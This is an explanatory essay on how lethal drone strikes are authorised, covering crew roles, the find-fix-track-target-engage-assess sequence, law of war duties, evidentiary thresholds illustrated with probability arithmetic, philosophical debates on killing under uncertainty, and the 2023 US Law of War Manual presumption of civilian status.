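# Human Authorisation of Lethal Drone Strikes: What Must Be Known, and by Whom, Before Firing

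## Who takes part in an armed drone strike and in what order

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself a weapon. Most drones are unarmed and do surveillance or civilian work such as mapping. Armed drones are now central to many military operations, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. Before an armed drone attacks, somebody normally has to decide that it should. How many people share that decision, and how long they have to make it, depends a good deal on the kind of aircraft.

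### Kinds of armed drone

The best-documented armed drones are large remotely piloted aircraft, above all the American MQ-9 Reaper. It flies at medium altitude for many hours, with infrared and daylight cameras and a laser that measures distance and marks targets for guided weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), its crew usually controls it by satellite from the continental United States. Britain flew Reapers from 2007 until 2025. In a Royal Air Force interview, a British sensor operator described flights of nearly 20 hours in which the crew might search caves for insurgents and then switch at short notice to following moving targets through a city. Crews mostly watch and strike only when called upon, and the Royal Air Force gives intelligence gathering as the Reaper's main function.

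A loitering munition has a built-in warhead and circles over an area until it strikes, so it does not come back. The operator of the American Switchblade, for example, watches a video feed and designates the target, according to Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem*. Loitering munitions are one type of "one-way attack" drone. Some other types fly to a location that somebody chose before launch. In *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann finds that better guidance and propulsion are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles.

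First-person-view (FPV) drones are smaller and much cheaper. The pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera, and crashes the drone into a target, drops a munition from it or uses it to scout. Russian and Ukrainian forces both began using FPV drones in late 2022 and by 2023 depended heavily on them, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, puts the price of a quadcopter with a grenade strapped to it at $400. The usual payload has roughly the effect of a 60 mm mortar round, which is easily enough to kill.

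### The people involved

A Reaper mission needs two crews. A launch and recovery crew near the airfield handles take-off and landing, and a mission crew in the United States handles everything in between, as Clausen explains in *Flying the RPA mission*, an article for the US Air Force's news service.

The pilot, an officer, commands the aircraft and fires its weapons. The sensor operator aims the cameras and, after the pilot releases a laser-guided missile, holds the laser on the target to guide it. The third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, collects information about the target and keeps the other two in touch with ground troops, command centres and intelligence agencies. The U.S. Air Force's *MICs provide vital support to Predator, Reaper mission* describes the coordinator's work as a combat job that few outsiders know about. Britain used the same three posts on the Reaper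 and has kept them for its successor, the Protector.

Video analysts support the crew, often from another continent. They work in the Distributed Common Ground System, a network with sites that include Langley in Virginia and Ramstein in Germany. Clausen writes in a public-relations article that these analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, but gives no error rate. At that time, an analyst reported on the video from one aircraft even when the answer lay in another source. Carriere reports in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components* that in 2025 the Air Force finished moving its analysts into teams that work on a problem with whatever data they can get, including satellite data.

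In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law*, Weizmann, an ICRC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, suggests that a drone crew supported by analysts may suffer less from information overload than the lone pilot of a fighter-bomber. But Weizmann also notes the concern that operators can process only so much data at once, and that some of it will be contradictory.

Three more people take part once an attack is being considered. The air controller, whom American forces call a joint terminal attack controller, works with the troops on the ground, plans the strike with the crew and gives them clearance to fire. The legal adviser checks the proposed attack against the law and the force's own orders, but only advises. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* leaves the final decision to commanders and operators. The approving commander holds target engagement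 authority, the power to approve an attack on a given target. In the strikes that Thompson describes in *Cleared hot*, another Air Force news article, this was the first one-star general above the ground force commander.

The British also use a policy adviser, who checks before a flight that the mission fits government policy as well as the law. This check matters most in a coalition, where each partner has its own policy.

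A strike by a small drone involves far fewer people. The British Army trains attack-drone teams of a commander and three or four operators, according to *Crash and burn* in its magazine, Soldier. Ukrainian pilots usually work close to the front with a navigator and live video from scout drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). An article in The Cove warns that a soldier working alone with an FPV controller can find a target, decide to attack it and hit it within seconds, with nobody else confirming what it is.

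### From finding a target to attacking it

American forces divide the path from first sighting to attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Many people in the military call this the kill chain. The wording goes back to a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that American forces would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Other countries use much the same steps. In a note to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy sets out a nearly identical sequence with an extra step, "exploit", before the assessment.

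The fullest public account of this sequence is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting. The first step is *find*, in which a sensor detects a possible target and staff decide how to handle it. They may pursue it at once, pass it to planners who have more time, keep looking, or discard it. If it turns out to be something protected, such as a hospital, they may add it to the no-strike list.

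To *fix* a target is to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The crew and analysts concentrate their sensors on it and estimate how long it will stay exposed. By the end of this step they should have a position accurate enough to aim at and positive identification, which is the judgement, to a required level of certainty, that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. They then *track* it, which means keeping it in view. If they lose it, for example when a car enters a tunnel, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again, because the car they see leaving may be a different one.

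In the first three steps, people watch and form a view of what they see, which strongly influences later decisions. The decision to kill comes in the fourth step, called *target*. Staff check the proposed attack against the law, their orders and the lists of protected and restricted sites. They prepare a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. They then match weapons to the target and recommend an option, and the commander decides whether to approve it. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps because so many requirements must be met.

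To *engage* is to carry out the decision. The crew must receive and understand the order. Identification continues throughout the attack because a change on the ground may still affect the decision. Last, the crew and analysts *assess* whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether to strike again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that this first assessment generally provides too little information to recommend another attack, though a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss.

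Formally, the line between watching and killing falls between the third and fourth steps, but it can be hard to see in practice because staff often run several steps in parallel. A Reaper also carries both cameras and missiles, so one crew can go through the entire sequence with one aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, the fourth and fifth steps may follow "with a much abbreviated coordination and approval process", so work that takes a headquarters hours may take minutes.

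A Ukrainian strike reported by CEPA, a Washington think tank, followed much the same steps with a handful of people. A reconnaissance drone detected movement at a tree line and zoomed in on a Russian vehicle. The unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, then ordered a strike, which was the fourth step and came before the attacking drone had taken off. That second drone launched about 20 km away, and its software stayed locked on the vehicle despite a poor radio link. More drones then confirmed the hit.

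### Planned attacks, sudden ones and self-defence

How long the steps take depends mostly on whether forces expected the target. In deliberate targeting, they plan the attack in advance and have time to gather and review evidence. They may schedule the attack for a set hour or keep aircraft on call. They make most of the judgements before the aircraft is overhead, and the crew's job is to check that those judgements still hold and call off the attack if they do not.

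Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or change too late for the planned process, typically within the current 24-hour cycle of operations. Planners can schedule an attack on most mobile targets, and a building can become an urgent target overnight, so the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to assume that planned attacks are on buildings and sudden ones on vehicles.

An officer of the 432nd Wing, which flew Reapers and the older Predators, told Thompson that most of its strikes were dynamic. This is the only American drone unit for which there is a public statement on the matter. Thompson adds that it could take anywhere from a few minutes to several hours to go from identifying a target to striking it, but the undated article gives no figures for how often a crew had only minutes. The time available also matters legally. As Weizmann explains, when a target appears suddenly and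 the chance to strike is brief, attackers have to analyse it faster, and some of the usual checks may not be feasible.

Either kind of operation can involve self-defence, which means using force to stop an attack that is under way or about to begin. America's standing rules describe self-defence as an inherent right and treat it separately from force used to accomplish a mission. One Reaper pilot told Thompson of killing fighters who were attacking friendly troops 15 metres away. In a case like that, nobody needs weeks of surveillance to establish that the fighters are hostile, but the crew still has to tell them apart from the friendly troops on the screen.

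### The law and the orders

In an armed conflict, drone strikes come under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, like any other attack. It imposes three basic duties on those who plan, approve and carry out a strike:

- **Distinction:** they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, except civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting at the time.
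- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm.

The U.S. Air Force gives the example of an armoured vehicle parked at a school. The vehicle is a military objective, so the rule of distinction does not forbid attacking it. The commander must still weigh the harm to people in and around the school against the value of destroying it. Precautions might mean using a smaller weapon or waiting until the children have gone home. These rules do not settle how sure the commander must be that the vehicle is what it appears to be, and governments and lawyers disagree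 about it.

Outside armed conflict, the much stricter rules of human rights law apply. Officials may use lethal force only against a grave threat to life, and only when less extreme means would not be enough. The boundary between human rights law and the law of war is disputed. On one view, the law of war still governs an attack on a fighter who has moved to a country at peace, because the armed conflict follows the fighter there. Weizmann and the ICRC reject that view.

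In addition to the law, armed forces must follow rules of engagement, which are their state's orders on when and how they may use force. These rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. They can forbid a weapon that the law permits or reserve certain targets for a more senior officer, so a crew may propose a lawful attack that it is not allowed to carry out. More than one set of rules may be in force in the same area. In Afghanistan, for example, both NATO and American rules were in force, and operators had to know which applied to their mission and who could authorise an attack. Daily instructions or the file on a particular target may add further restrictions.

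The U.S. Air Force reasons that following the rules of engagement should guarantee compliance with the law, because the rules can only be stricter than the law. That is true only to the extent that the people applying the rules have understood the situation. Whatever the aircraft and however short the time, they must determine whether the target is lawful, who else the attack would harm, and who may authorise it.

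## Why killing requires more evidence than watching

If a commander sends a drone to follow the wrong person, the order can be cancelled, and the harm is limited to some lost privacy and wasted flying hours. A missile strike on the wrong person cannot be undone. Watching also produces evidence, including evidence that the suspicion was mistaken, whereas a strike usually ends the inquiry. *Firing Blind* (Maass and Currier, 2015) describes a leaked Pentagon study of American operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, three-quarters of which were strikes. After a strike, there was typically nobody on the ground to collect the dead person's phone or papers, or to question suspects, so the study recommended more captures.

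American police law handles the same difference with a sliding scale. Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, explains that the state needs more information for a graver intrusion. Mere suspicion is enough to open an investigation. A brief street stop takes reasonable suspicion, based on facts the police can state. An arrest takes a "fair probability" of guilt, and prison takes proof beyond reasonable doubt. In one case that Corn discusses, the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of all three men in a car where police had found cocaine, although it might have belonged to only one of them. Police can release a man they arrested by mistake. Corn, a law professor and former US Army officer, wants a similar scale for military targeting, but not one that holds soldiers to police rules.

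### What the public rules require

No armed force appears to publish a standard of evidence for assigning a drone to watch someone. The closest American documents deal mainly with need and priority. Under U.S. Space Force guidance (2025), intelligence staff validate and rank each request for collection. A surveillance handbook from the Joint Chiefs of Staff refers to persistent surveillance of "a designated geographic area or a specific mission set", so a drone may watch a road or a village before anyone suspects a particular person. Under the Department of Defense's *DOD Procedures Governing Activities of Intel Components* (2014), electronic surveillance must, among other conditions, be necessary to obtain significant foreign intelligence that less intrusive methods could not reasonably obtain.

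The US government's 2013 rulebook for terrorist watchlists comes closer to a test of evidence. Officials could list a person on "reasonable suspicion" without "concrete facts", the South China Morning Post reported. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's commentary, *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013), uncorroborated information could meet this standard, and some exceptions let officials list people for an innocent association with somebody already on the list. But the lists were mostly used to stop or search travellers, and adding a name did not place that person under drone surveillance, so the rulebook is only a rough guide to the evidence surveillance requires.

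The strike standard in the leaked Pentagon study was much stricter. *The Kill Chain*, an account of the documents by the American news site The Intercept, reports that a strike required "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence, with no contradictory intelligence and a low estimate of harm to bystanders. However, near certainty that a named person is present does not establish that the person is a lawful target. If a commander is 95% sure that the man on the screen is the man on the list, and 90% sure that the man on the list is a lawful target, the probability that both are true is about 86%.

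This comparison is harder to make for other countries. *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019), a doctoral thesis on the intelligence that American, British and German forces need before an attack, found Britain the most secretive of the three.

### A threshold for each decision

Simple arithmetic shows why killing should require much more evidence than watching. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *B* the benefit of a correct strike minus any expected harm to bystanders, *H* the harm of a wrong strike, and *W* the value of waiting, including whatever further watching might reveal.

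The expected value of striking is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, and it makes sense to strike only if this is greater than *W*. Rearranging gives:

*p* > (*H* + *W*) / (*B* + *H*)

The same formula works for surveillance, where *B* is the benefit of watching the right person and *H* is the harm of watching the wrong one. The numbers in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured these values.

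| Decision | *B* | *H* | *W* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, with nothing to gain from waiting | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Strike, when more watching would help | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Strike, when delay would cost lives | 1 | 9 | −2 | 0.70 |
| Watch | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | about 0.05 |

The value of waiting can be large, even when *p* is above the threshold. Suppose that *p* is 0.92, just above the threshold in the first row. Striking now is worth 0.92 − (0.08 × 9), or 0.20. If another day of watching would settle who the person is, the commander could then strike if the target was lawful and hold fire if not. Waiting is then worth 0.92 multiplied by the chance that the target will still be within reach, so it is better to wait unless that chance is below about 22%. The real advantage of waiting is smaller, because another day of video seldom settles the matter so completely.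 Still, a drone can stay overhead for many hours, which is a reason to demand more evidence before firing, because the crew can often get it.

The low threshold for watching assumes that spare aircraft are available. Maass and Currier report that keeping three continuous orbits over Yemen took an average of 15 flights a day. When several aircraft gathered over one target before a strike, other targets went unwatched. If watching one person means giving up surveillance worth 0.05 elsewhere, the threshold in the last row rises from about 5% to 29%. This may be why the published rules on surveillance deal more with priority than with how much evidence is required.

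### Combining several pieces of evidence

If fighters are rare, even a good indicator can leave a commander far less certain than a strike requires. In a hypothetical district of 20,000 people where 1 in 50 is a fighter, there are 400 fighters and 19,600 others. Analysts have an indicator, such as a pattern of phone calls, that flags 95% of the fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). These percentages are also illustrative, and probably overstate the accuracy of a real indicator.

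The indicator flags 380 fighters, but it also flags 5% of the large group of people who are not fighters, which is 980 people. Someone it flags therefore has only a 28% chance of being a fighter. On the numbers in the table, that would be enough to justify watching them but nowhere near enough to justify killing them.

Suppose analysts then apply a second indicator, equally accurate and independent of the first. Of the people already flagged, it picks out 361 fighters and 49 others, so the probability that a person it flags is a fighter rises to 88%, just short of the 90% threshold. A third such indicator leaves about 343 fighters and 2 others, which raises the probability to 99%.

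A negative result carries as much weight as a positive one. If the first two indicators are positive and the third is negative, the probability drops from 88% back to 28%. The Pentagon's rule that there be no contradictory intelligence therefore made sense, provided that analysts looked for such intelligence and passed it on.

All this depends on the indicators being independent. If a second report merely repeats the first in another form, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 28%. Partial overlap also keeps the probability well below the 88% that full independence gives. If the second indicator copies the first in half of cases and is independent otherwise, two positives give about 42%. Even if it copies the first in only a tenth of cases, the figure is about 72%.

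This was a practical problem in Yemen and Somalia, where signals intelligence made up more than half of what American forces collected on targets, and much of it came from foreign governments. According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, a drone could carry a device that imitated a phone mast and use it to locate a target's phone. Analysts then studied video of the person at that location. This nominally gave them two forms of intelligence, but they had used the phone's location to decide where to point the camera. The video could confirm that somebody was there, and perhaps that they had a phone, but not that the phone belonged to the right person. Michael Flynn, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Maass and Currier that signals need support from human sources because "what you really intercepted was the phone".

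Physical features such as height or gait can add independent evidence if analysts know from another source what the target looks like. A British document that Maass and Currier describe mentions clothing and gait as aids to identification. But if analysts' only description comes from earlier video of whoever was carrying the phone, a match shows only that the same person is carrying it again.

Relying on a single foreign partner can cause the same problem, since several reports may all come from one government with its own interests. In 2011, American officials said they had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials had not told them he was at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. One American official said, "We think we got played." The Yemeni government disputed this account.

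### The ethics of killing under uncertainty

Disturbingly, the threshold formula can allow a commander to deliberately kill someone who is probably a civilian. Suppose the person on the screen may be on the way to bomb a market, so that a correct strike would be worth 36 instead of 1, while *H* remains 9. The threshold falls to 20%, so the commander could fire even if the person were 80% likely to be a civilian.

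In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque objects to this kind of reasoning, which he calls the "Balancing Approach" and says leading states and many scholars have embraced. Haque argues that, whatever the military advantage, soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone they believe to be a civilian or do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty required depends on the harm each possible error would do. Suppose a correct strike would save one innocent life and a mistaken strike would take one. Giving the two lives equal weight would put the threshold at 50%, but Haque argues for a higher one because he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than letting one die.

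Haque argues that soldiers planning to kill someone who poses no immediate threat must, except in rare cases, have "conclusive reason" to believe that the person is a combatant. Many drone strikes away from a battlefield are planned killings of this kind. Soldiers must also accept whatever risk to themselves is needed to reach the required certainty, or hold their fire. A crew thousands of kilometres away runs almost no risk by continuing to watch, so it has little excuse for firing early unless people on the ground are in danger.

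*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not a combatant. It also rejects the extra weight that Haque gives to killing over letting die, on the ground that this counts the same consideration twice. That is fair as a warning, since nobody should add the special wrong of killing again if *H* already reflects it. But a preponderance of the evidence is a very low standard for a planned strike. It would allow an attack with a 49% chance of killing a civilian, even when another day of watching would do no harm.

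In *Risky Killing* (2017), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse in itself, as well as more blameworthy, when the risk of doing so was higher. In his example, a demolition worker called Allie blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, she had every reason to think the building was empty, and the chance that someone was there was 1%. In another, she had heard a voice, and the chance was 80%. By going ahead at 80%, Allie shows that she values an innocent life at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition, whereas her choice at 1% is consistent with valuing it at up to 100 times the profit.

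The same inference works for a strike. With *W* at zero, a commander who fires when 75% sure is acting as if killing the wrong person were at most three times as bad as killing the right one is good. At 50%, the two count as equal. Commanders may never think in these terms, but the odds they accept still imply a judgement about how bad it is to kill the wrong person relative to the good of killing the right one.

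Lazar's second argument is about security. People are secure only if their safety does not depend on luck, and someone willing to kill at 80% risk would also kill at any lower risk. This seems especially relevant to a standing policy on strikes, since everyone who might look suspicious from the air lives under it.

Lazar contrasts this view with a simpler test, attributed to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, of whether an action is sufficiently likely to be wrong. This test is easier to write into orders, but it does not distinguish a strike that barely passes from one that passes easily. Lazar's view would make *H* itself grow with the risk of error. In practice, this may change little when the standard is already high. For example, if *H* rises steadily from 9 when error is almost impossible to 18 when it is almost certain, the threshold rises only from 90% to about 91%.

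A lawful target also differs from what these philosophers call a liable one. For Lazar, people are liable to be killed only if killing them is a necessary and proportionate way to avert an unjustified threat for which they are sufficiently responsible. A fighter with little responsibility for any such threat could be a lawful target without being liable. McMahan writes in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* that the problem of killing people who are not liable "is more extensive than it may seem". The *p* in the formula therefore measures only the chance that a strike is lawful, and the moral case for the strike may be weaker than the legal one.

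A more radical objection is that we cannot assign a value to violating a person's right to life and then discount it by the probability of the violation. Tenenbaum (2017) defends a version of this in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. Suppose a driver wants to take a truck across farmland where children often run, too small to be seen from the cab. If there is a significant risk of hitting a child, the driver may not cross to sell wheat, or even to deliver food to a famine. But at harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, the driver of the food truck ought to cross.

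Tenenbaum accepts that risk matters, but denies that the driver should multiply the value of a child's life by the probability of killing one. Moral rules apply to intentional acts, and a change in the risk changes the kind of act. For drones, this would mean that firing at a probable civilian is a different act from firing at a fighter when the chance of error is remote, and a larger military benefit cannot turn the first into the second. This explains very well what is wrong with the market example, but is much less help to a commander deciding whether a 93% chance is good enough.

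In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar answers that probabilities are compatible with rights. *H* can include the wrong of violating a right, and the special weight that people should give to wrongs they commit themselves. But Lazar gives up the usual justification from long-run averages. At a threshold of exactly 90%, a hundred strikes would kill 90 lawful targets and 10 other people, and the table's values would put the total at zero (90 × 1 − 10 × 9), which is breaking even if only totals matter. Someone who believes in rights, however, cannot tell the families of the ten that the other strikes made up for their deaths.

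Repeated strikes are a further problem for any threshold. If ten strikes each have a 95% chance of being correct, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong, so a campaign can seem to fail a threshold that each of its strikes meets. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that rights belong to individual people and not to groups, so the question is how likely each person is to be innocent. Even if that settles whether each strike is permissible, the officials who approve a campaign should still ask how many innocent people it will probably kill.

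The formula is most useful for showing what should raise or lower the standard of proof, such as the chance of learning more. Haque is right that it also needs a minimum standard that no benefit can lower. Lazar points out that one can always reproduce such a rule by adjusting the formula's values, for example by making *H* enormous whenever the target is probably a civilian. But the moral judgement is then made in choosing *H*, so the formula cannot justify it.

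### The harm done by watching

The low threshold for surveillance depends on the assumption that watching the wrong person does very little harm, but people who have lived under armed drones describe greater harm. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) quotes earlier research that found immense stress and disrupted livelihoods in communities near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. One interviewee said that people tried to avoid visiting each other's homes and befriending strangers because they could not tell who might be a target.

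Much of this fear comes from the strikes, so the interviews cannot show how much harm watching does by itself. But people on the ground cannot know whether a drone overhead is there to watch or to kill. If the harm of wrongly watching someone were 0.1 instead of 0.01, with the other values in the table unchanged, the threshold for surveillance would rise from about 5% to 33%.

Loose criteria for watching can also lead to mistaken killings, because analysts may later propose the people under surveillance as targets. In an interview on Democracy Now!'s *Precisely Wrong* (2015), the journalist Cora Currier said that staff in the Yemen and Somalia campaigns gathered intelligence on people already under surveillance and condensed it into a short summary, known as a "baseball card", which went up the chain of command. Senior officials who see such a card act on the assumption that earlier checks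 have weeded out questionable names, according to *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*, an article on the American national security law site Lawfare.

The base rate shows why that assumption matters. If 1 in 10 of the people under surveillance is a fighter, someone with the same two independent positive indicators as before has a 98% chance of being one. If the criteria for surveillance are so loose that only 1 in 200 is a fighter, the same evidence gives a chance of about 64%. The card might look identical in both cases, so the official reading it needs to know how the person came under surveillance.

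Long observation can make an innocent person look more guilty if the file records false alarms but leaves out the occasions when nothing happened. If analysts check an innocent person for suspicious behaviour 20 times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The original tip can also mislead if analysts use it to justify the surveillance and then present it in the strike file as new evidence. Raman and colleagues note that drone operators can influence the judgement of whether a strike meets the required certainty because they have watched the target for so long. Their knowledge is valuable, but someone who has followed a suspected fighter for weeks may find it hard to see the suspect as an ordinary person.

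## How certain the law of war requires an attacker to be

The treaties on the law of war set no numerical threshold for certainty, such as 50% or 90%. An attacker must check the target and, if doubt remains, treat it as civilian. Both duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have ratified, including Britain and Ukraine.

The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, so they are bound mainly by customary law, the rules that arise when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The protocol also applies mostly to wars between states, so even states that have ratified it must look to customary law for strikes on an armed group such as al-Qaeda.

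### The doubt rule and the duty to verify

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) gives similar protection to homes, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Nasu and Watts point out in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023) that this presumption does not extend to means of transport or communications facilities. A drone crew that is unsure about a house must therefore presume that it is not in military use, but need not presume the same about a truck. Under Article 50(1), the crew must still treat anyone in the truck as a civilian if it doubts that person's status.

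Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This duty is separate from the doubt rule, so a crew that has made every feasible check must still hold fire if it seriously doubts that its target is a fighter. Skipping an easy check breaches the duty to verify, even if the crew feels sure and the target turns out to be a fighter.

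When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Boothby (2023), in *A Commentary on the Amendments*, says this is now the generally accepted meaning. Under this definition, an attacker need not do everything physically possible. An aircraft may be able to keep watching for another hour, for example, but doing so is not practicable if it leaves a patrol elsewhere without cover.

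Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, thinks the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target may cover more than armed forces admit. The US Department of Defense treats measures against cognitive bias, such as having a separate team challenge an identification, as good practice that the law does not require. Boothby argues that if a force knows that bias leads to mistaken identifications and that such measures help, the duty includes taking them. That seems right, particularly for drone crews and analysts who have watched the same suspect for weeks.

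States do not treat the doubt rule as forbidding an attack whenever any doubt remains, although that is its literal meaning. Britain limits it to cases of "substantial doubt". Norway's military manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the target was a combatant. The West Point law professor Michael Schmitt argues in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) that the negotiators never intended every doubt to rule out an attack.

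Understandably, none of these readings sets a percentage. Soldiers cannot measure the probability that a man in a doorway is a fighter, and several delegations at the negotiations wanted a rule that soldiers would readily understand. A figure would also have forced governments to agree in public on how often they could kill the wrong person. In a 2019 article in the Harvard National Security Journal, Schmitt and Lieutenant Colonel Michael Schauss argued that a fixed threshold cannot properly balance military need against the danger to civilians, because both vary from one attack to the next.

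### How the American position changed

The Law of War Manual is the US Department of Defense's legal guide for its personnel. From its first edition in 2015 until 2023, it stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The department's lawyers reasoned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage enemies to hide among civilians. Even then, the Manual ruled out attacks for "merely hypothetical or speculative" reasons.

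In 2016 Schmitt and two other law professors, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, called the denial of a presumption "clearly mistaken". They asked the department to accept, at a minimum, that an officer must presume someone is a civilian if there is little or no reason to think otherwise, if most of the evidence suggests that the person is a civilian, or if the officer is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target.

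The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised Congress a review in 2022, and the revised Manual appeared on 31 July 2023. The department's press release, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, described a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), in the American Journal of International Law, commanders must have "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and must exercise professional judgement. There is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. But speculation is not enough. For example,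 a commander may not attack someone merely for being a man of military age.

A new section lists feasible ways to verify a target, including checking it against no-strike lists, sending an aircraft to look, and reviewing old targets at reasonable intervals.

The presumption may have changed less than the headlines suggested. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, reasons that an attacker needs the same evidence under the old and new versions of the Manual. The old version presumed nothing about the status of the person on the screen, while the new one presumes the person is a civilian until information shows otherwise. Voss notes an argument that the new presumption will make commanders more careful in doubtful cases. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about commanders' psychology, and the Manual does not specify how much evidence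 overcomes the presumption.

The revision also did not change a definition that may matter more, because a high standard of certainty gives little protection if the category of lawful targets is too broad. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the Manual counts some acts that substantially help an enemy to "sustain combat operations" as direct participation. Voss warns that this could be stretched to cover workers at an oil refinery whose revenue pays for the war. A commander who was 99% sure that someone worked at the refinery could then conclude that the person was a lawful target, when most other governments would consider them a protected civilian.

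### The dispute over the presumption

Michael Meier, the Army's special assistant for law of war matters, defended the new text, saying it "more accurately reflects U.S. practice". A 2019 Army and Marine Corps handbook supports his claim, since it told troops to treat people and objects as civilian when in doubt.

But Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, notes in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023) that the same handbook called this "more restrictive" than the law required. Cox also found that the Army's legal handbooks from 2016 to 2022 rejected the presumption, and that the 2013 edition of the joint targeting manual never used the word. Meier therefore seems right that some American troops already had such an instruction, but that does not show that they had it because the law demanded it, as a customary rule requires.

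The case for a customary rule is stronger for buildings than for people. In 1999 the United States joined a treaty on mines and booby traps that contains the same presumption for homes and schools. In 1997, US officials had told the Senate that the treaty's ban on indiscriminate use was already customary law for all weapons. Schmitt takes their statement to cover the presumption, although Voss notes that they did not mention it explicitly. Schmitt also cites a 2004 appeal judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal in support of a customary rule for people. Nasu and Watts consider the question unsettled.

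Nasu and Watts mainly object to the word "presumption". The negotiators of Additional Protocol I replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on people, partly to avoid confusion with the legal presumption that protects captured fighters who claim to be prisoners of war. The protocol's rule also applies only when there is doubt, whereas the Manual's version seems to require soldiers to begin by treating everyone as a civilian. Nasu and Watts fear that troops will hesitate. They also ask whether the presumption would prevent a soldier from aiming at someone or measuring the range, which it should not, because neither is an attack.

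Cox reports that the military practitioners he consulted thought the presumption superfluous, and suggests that troops in the field may do best to ignore it. If so, it can hardly also be making them dangerously slow. Critics have a stronger argument when they say that the word "presumption" implies more than the Manual provides. The presumption of innocence in a criminal trial comes with a standard of proof for overcoming it, but the Manual sets no such standard for its own presumption and cautions in a footnote against thinking of combat as governed by rules of evidence.

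The July 2023 text still appears to be in force in December 2026, although no official statement confirms this. In August 2026 the department's page of *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still referred readers to the Manual and mentioned no replacement. Just Security's *Law of War Manual* page, which collects articles on the subject, had no news of a later edition in late November.

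The people and offices that help commanders apply the text have changed much more. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. The department may partly restore its civilian-protection programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

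### The sliding scale

American forces usually express the required standard as "reasonable certainty", a phrase in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's definition of positive identification. Israel said it applied the same standard to people and buildings in Gaza in 2014. According to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, the amount of evidence required depends on the situation. It should be very high when senior officials have good intelligence, days or weeks to decide, several chances to strike and no threat to their own personnel. The law itself may then require something close to the "near certainty" that American presidents have demanded as policy.

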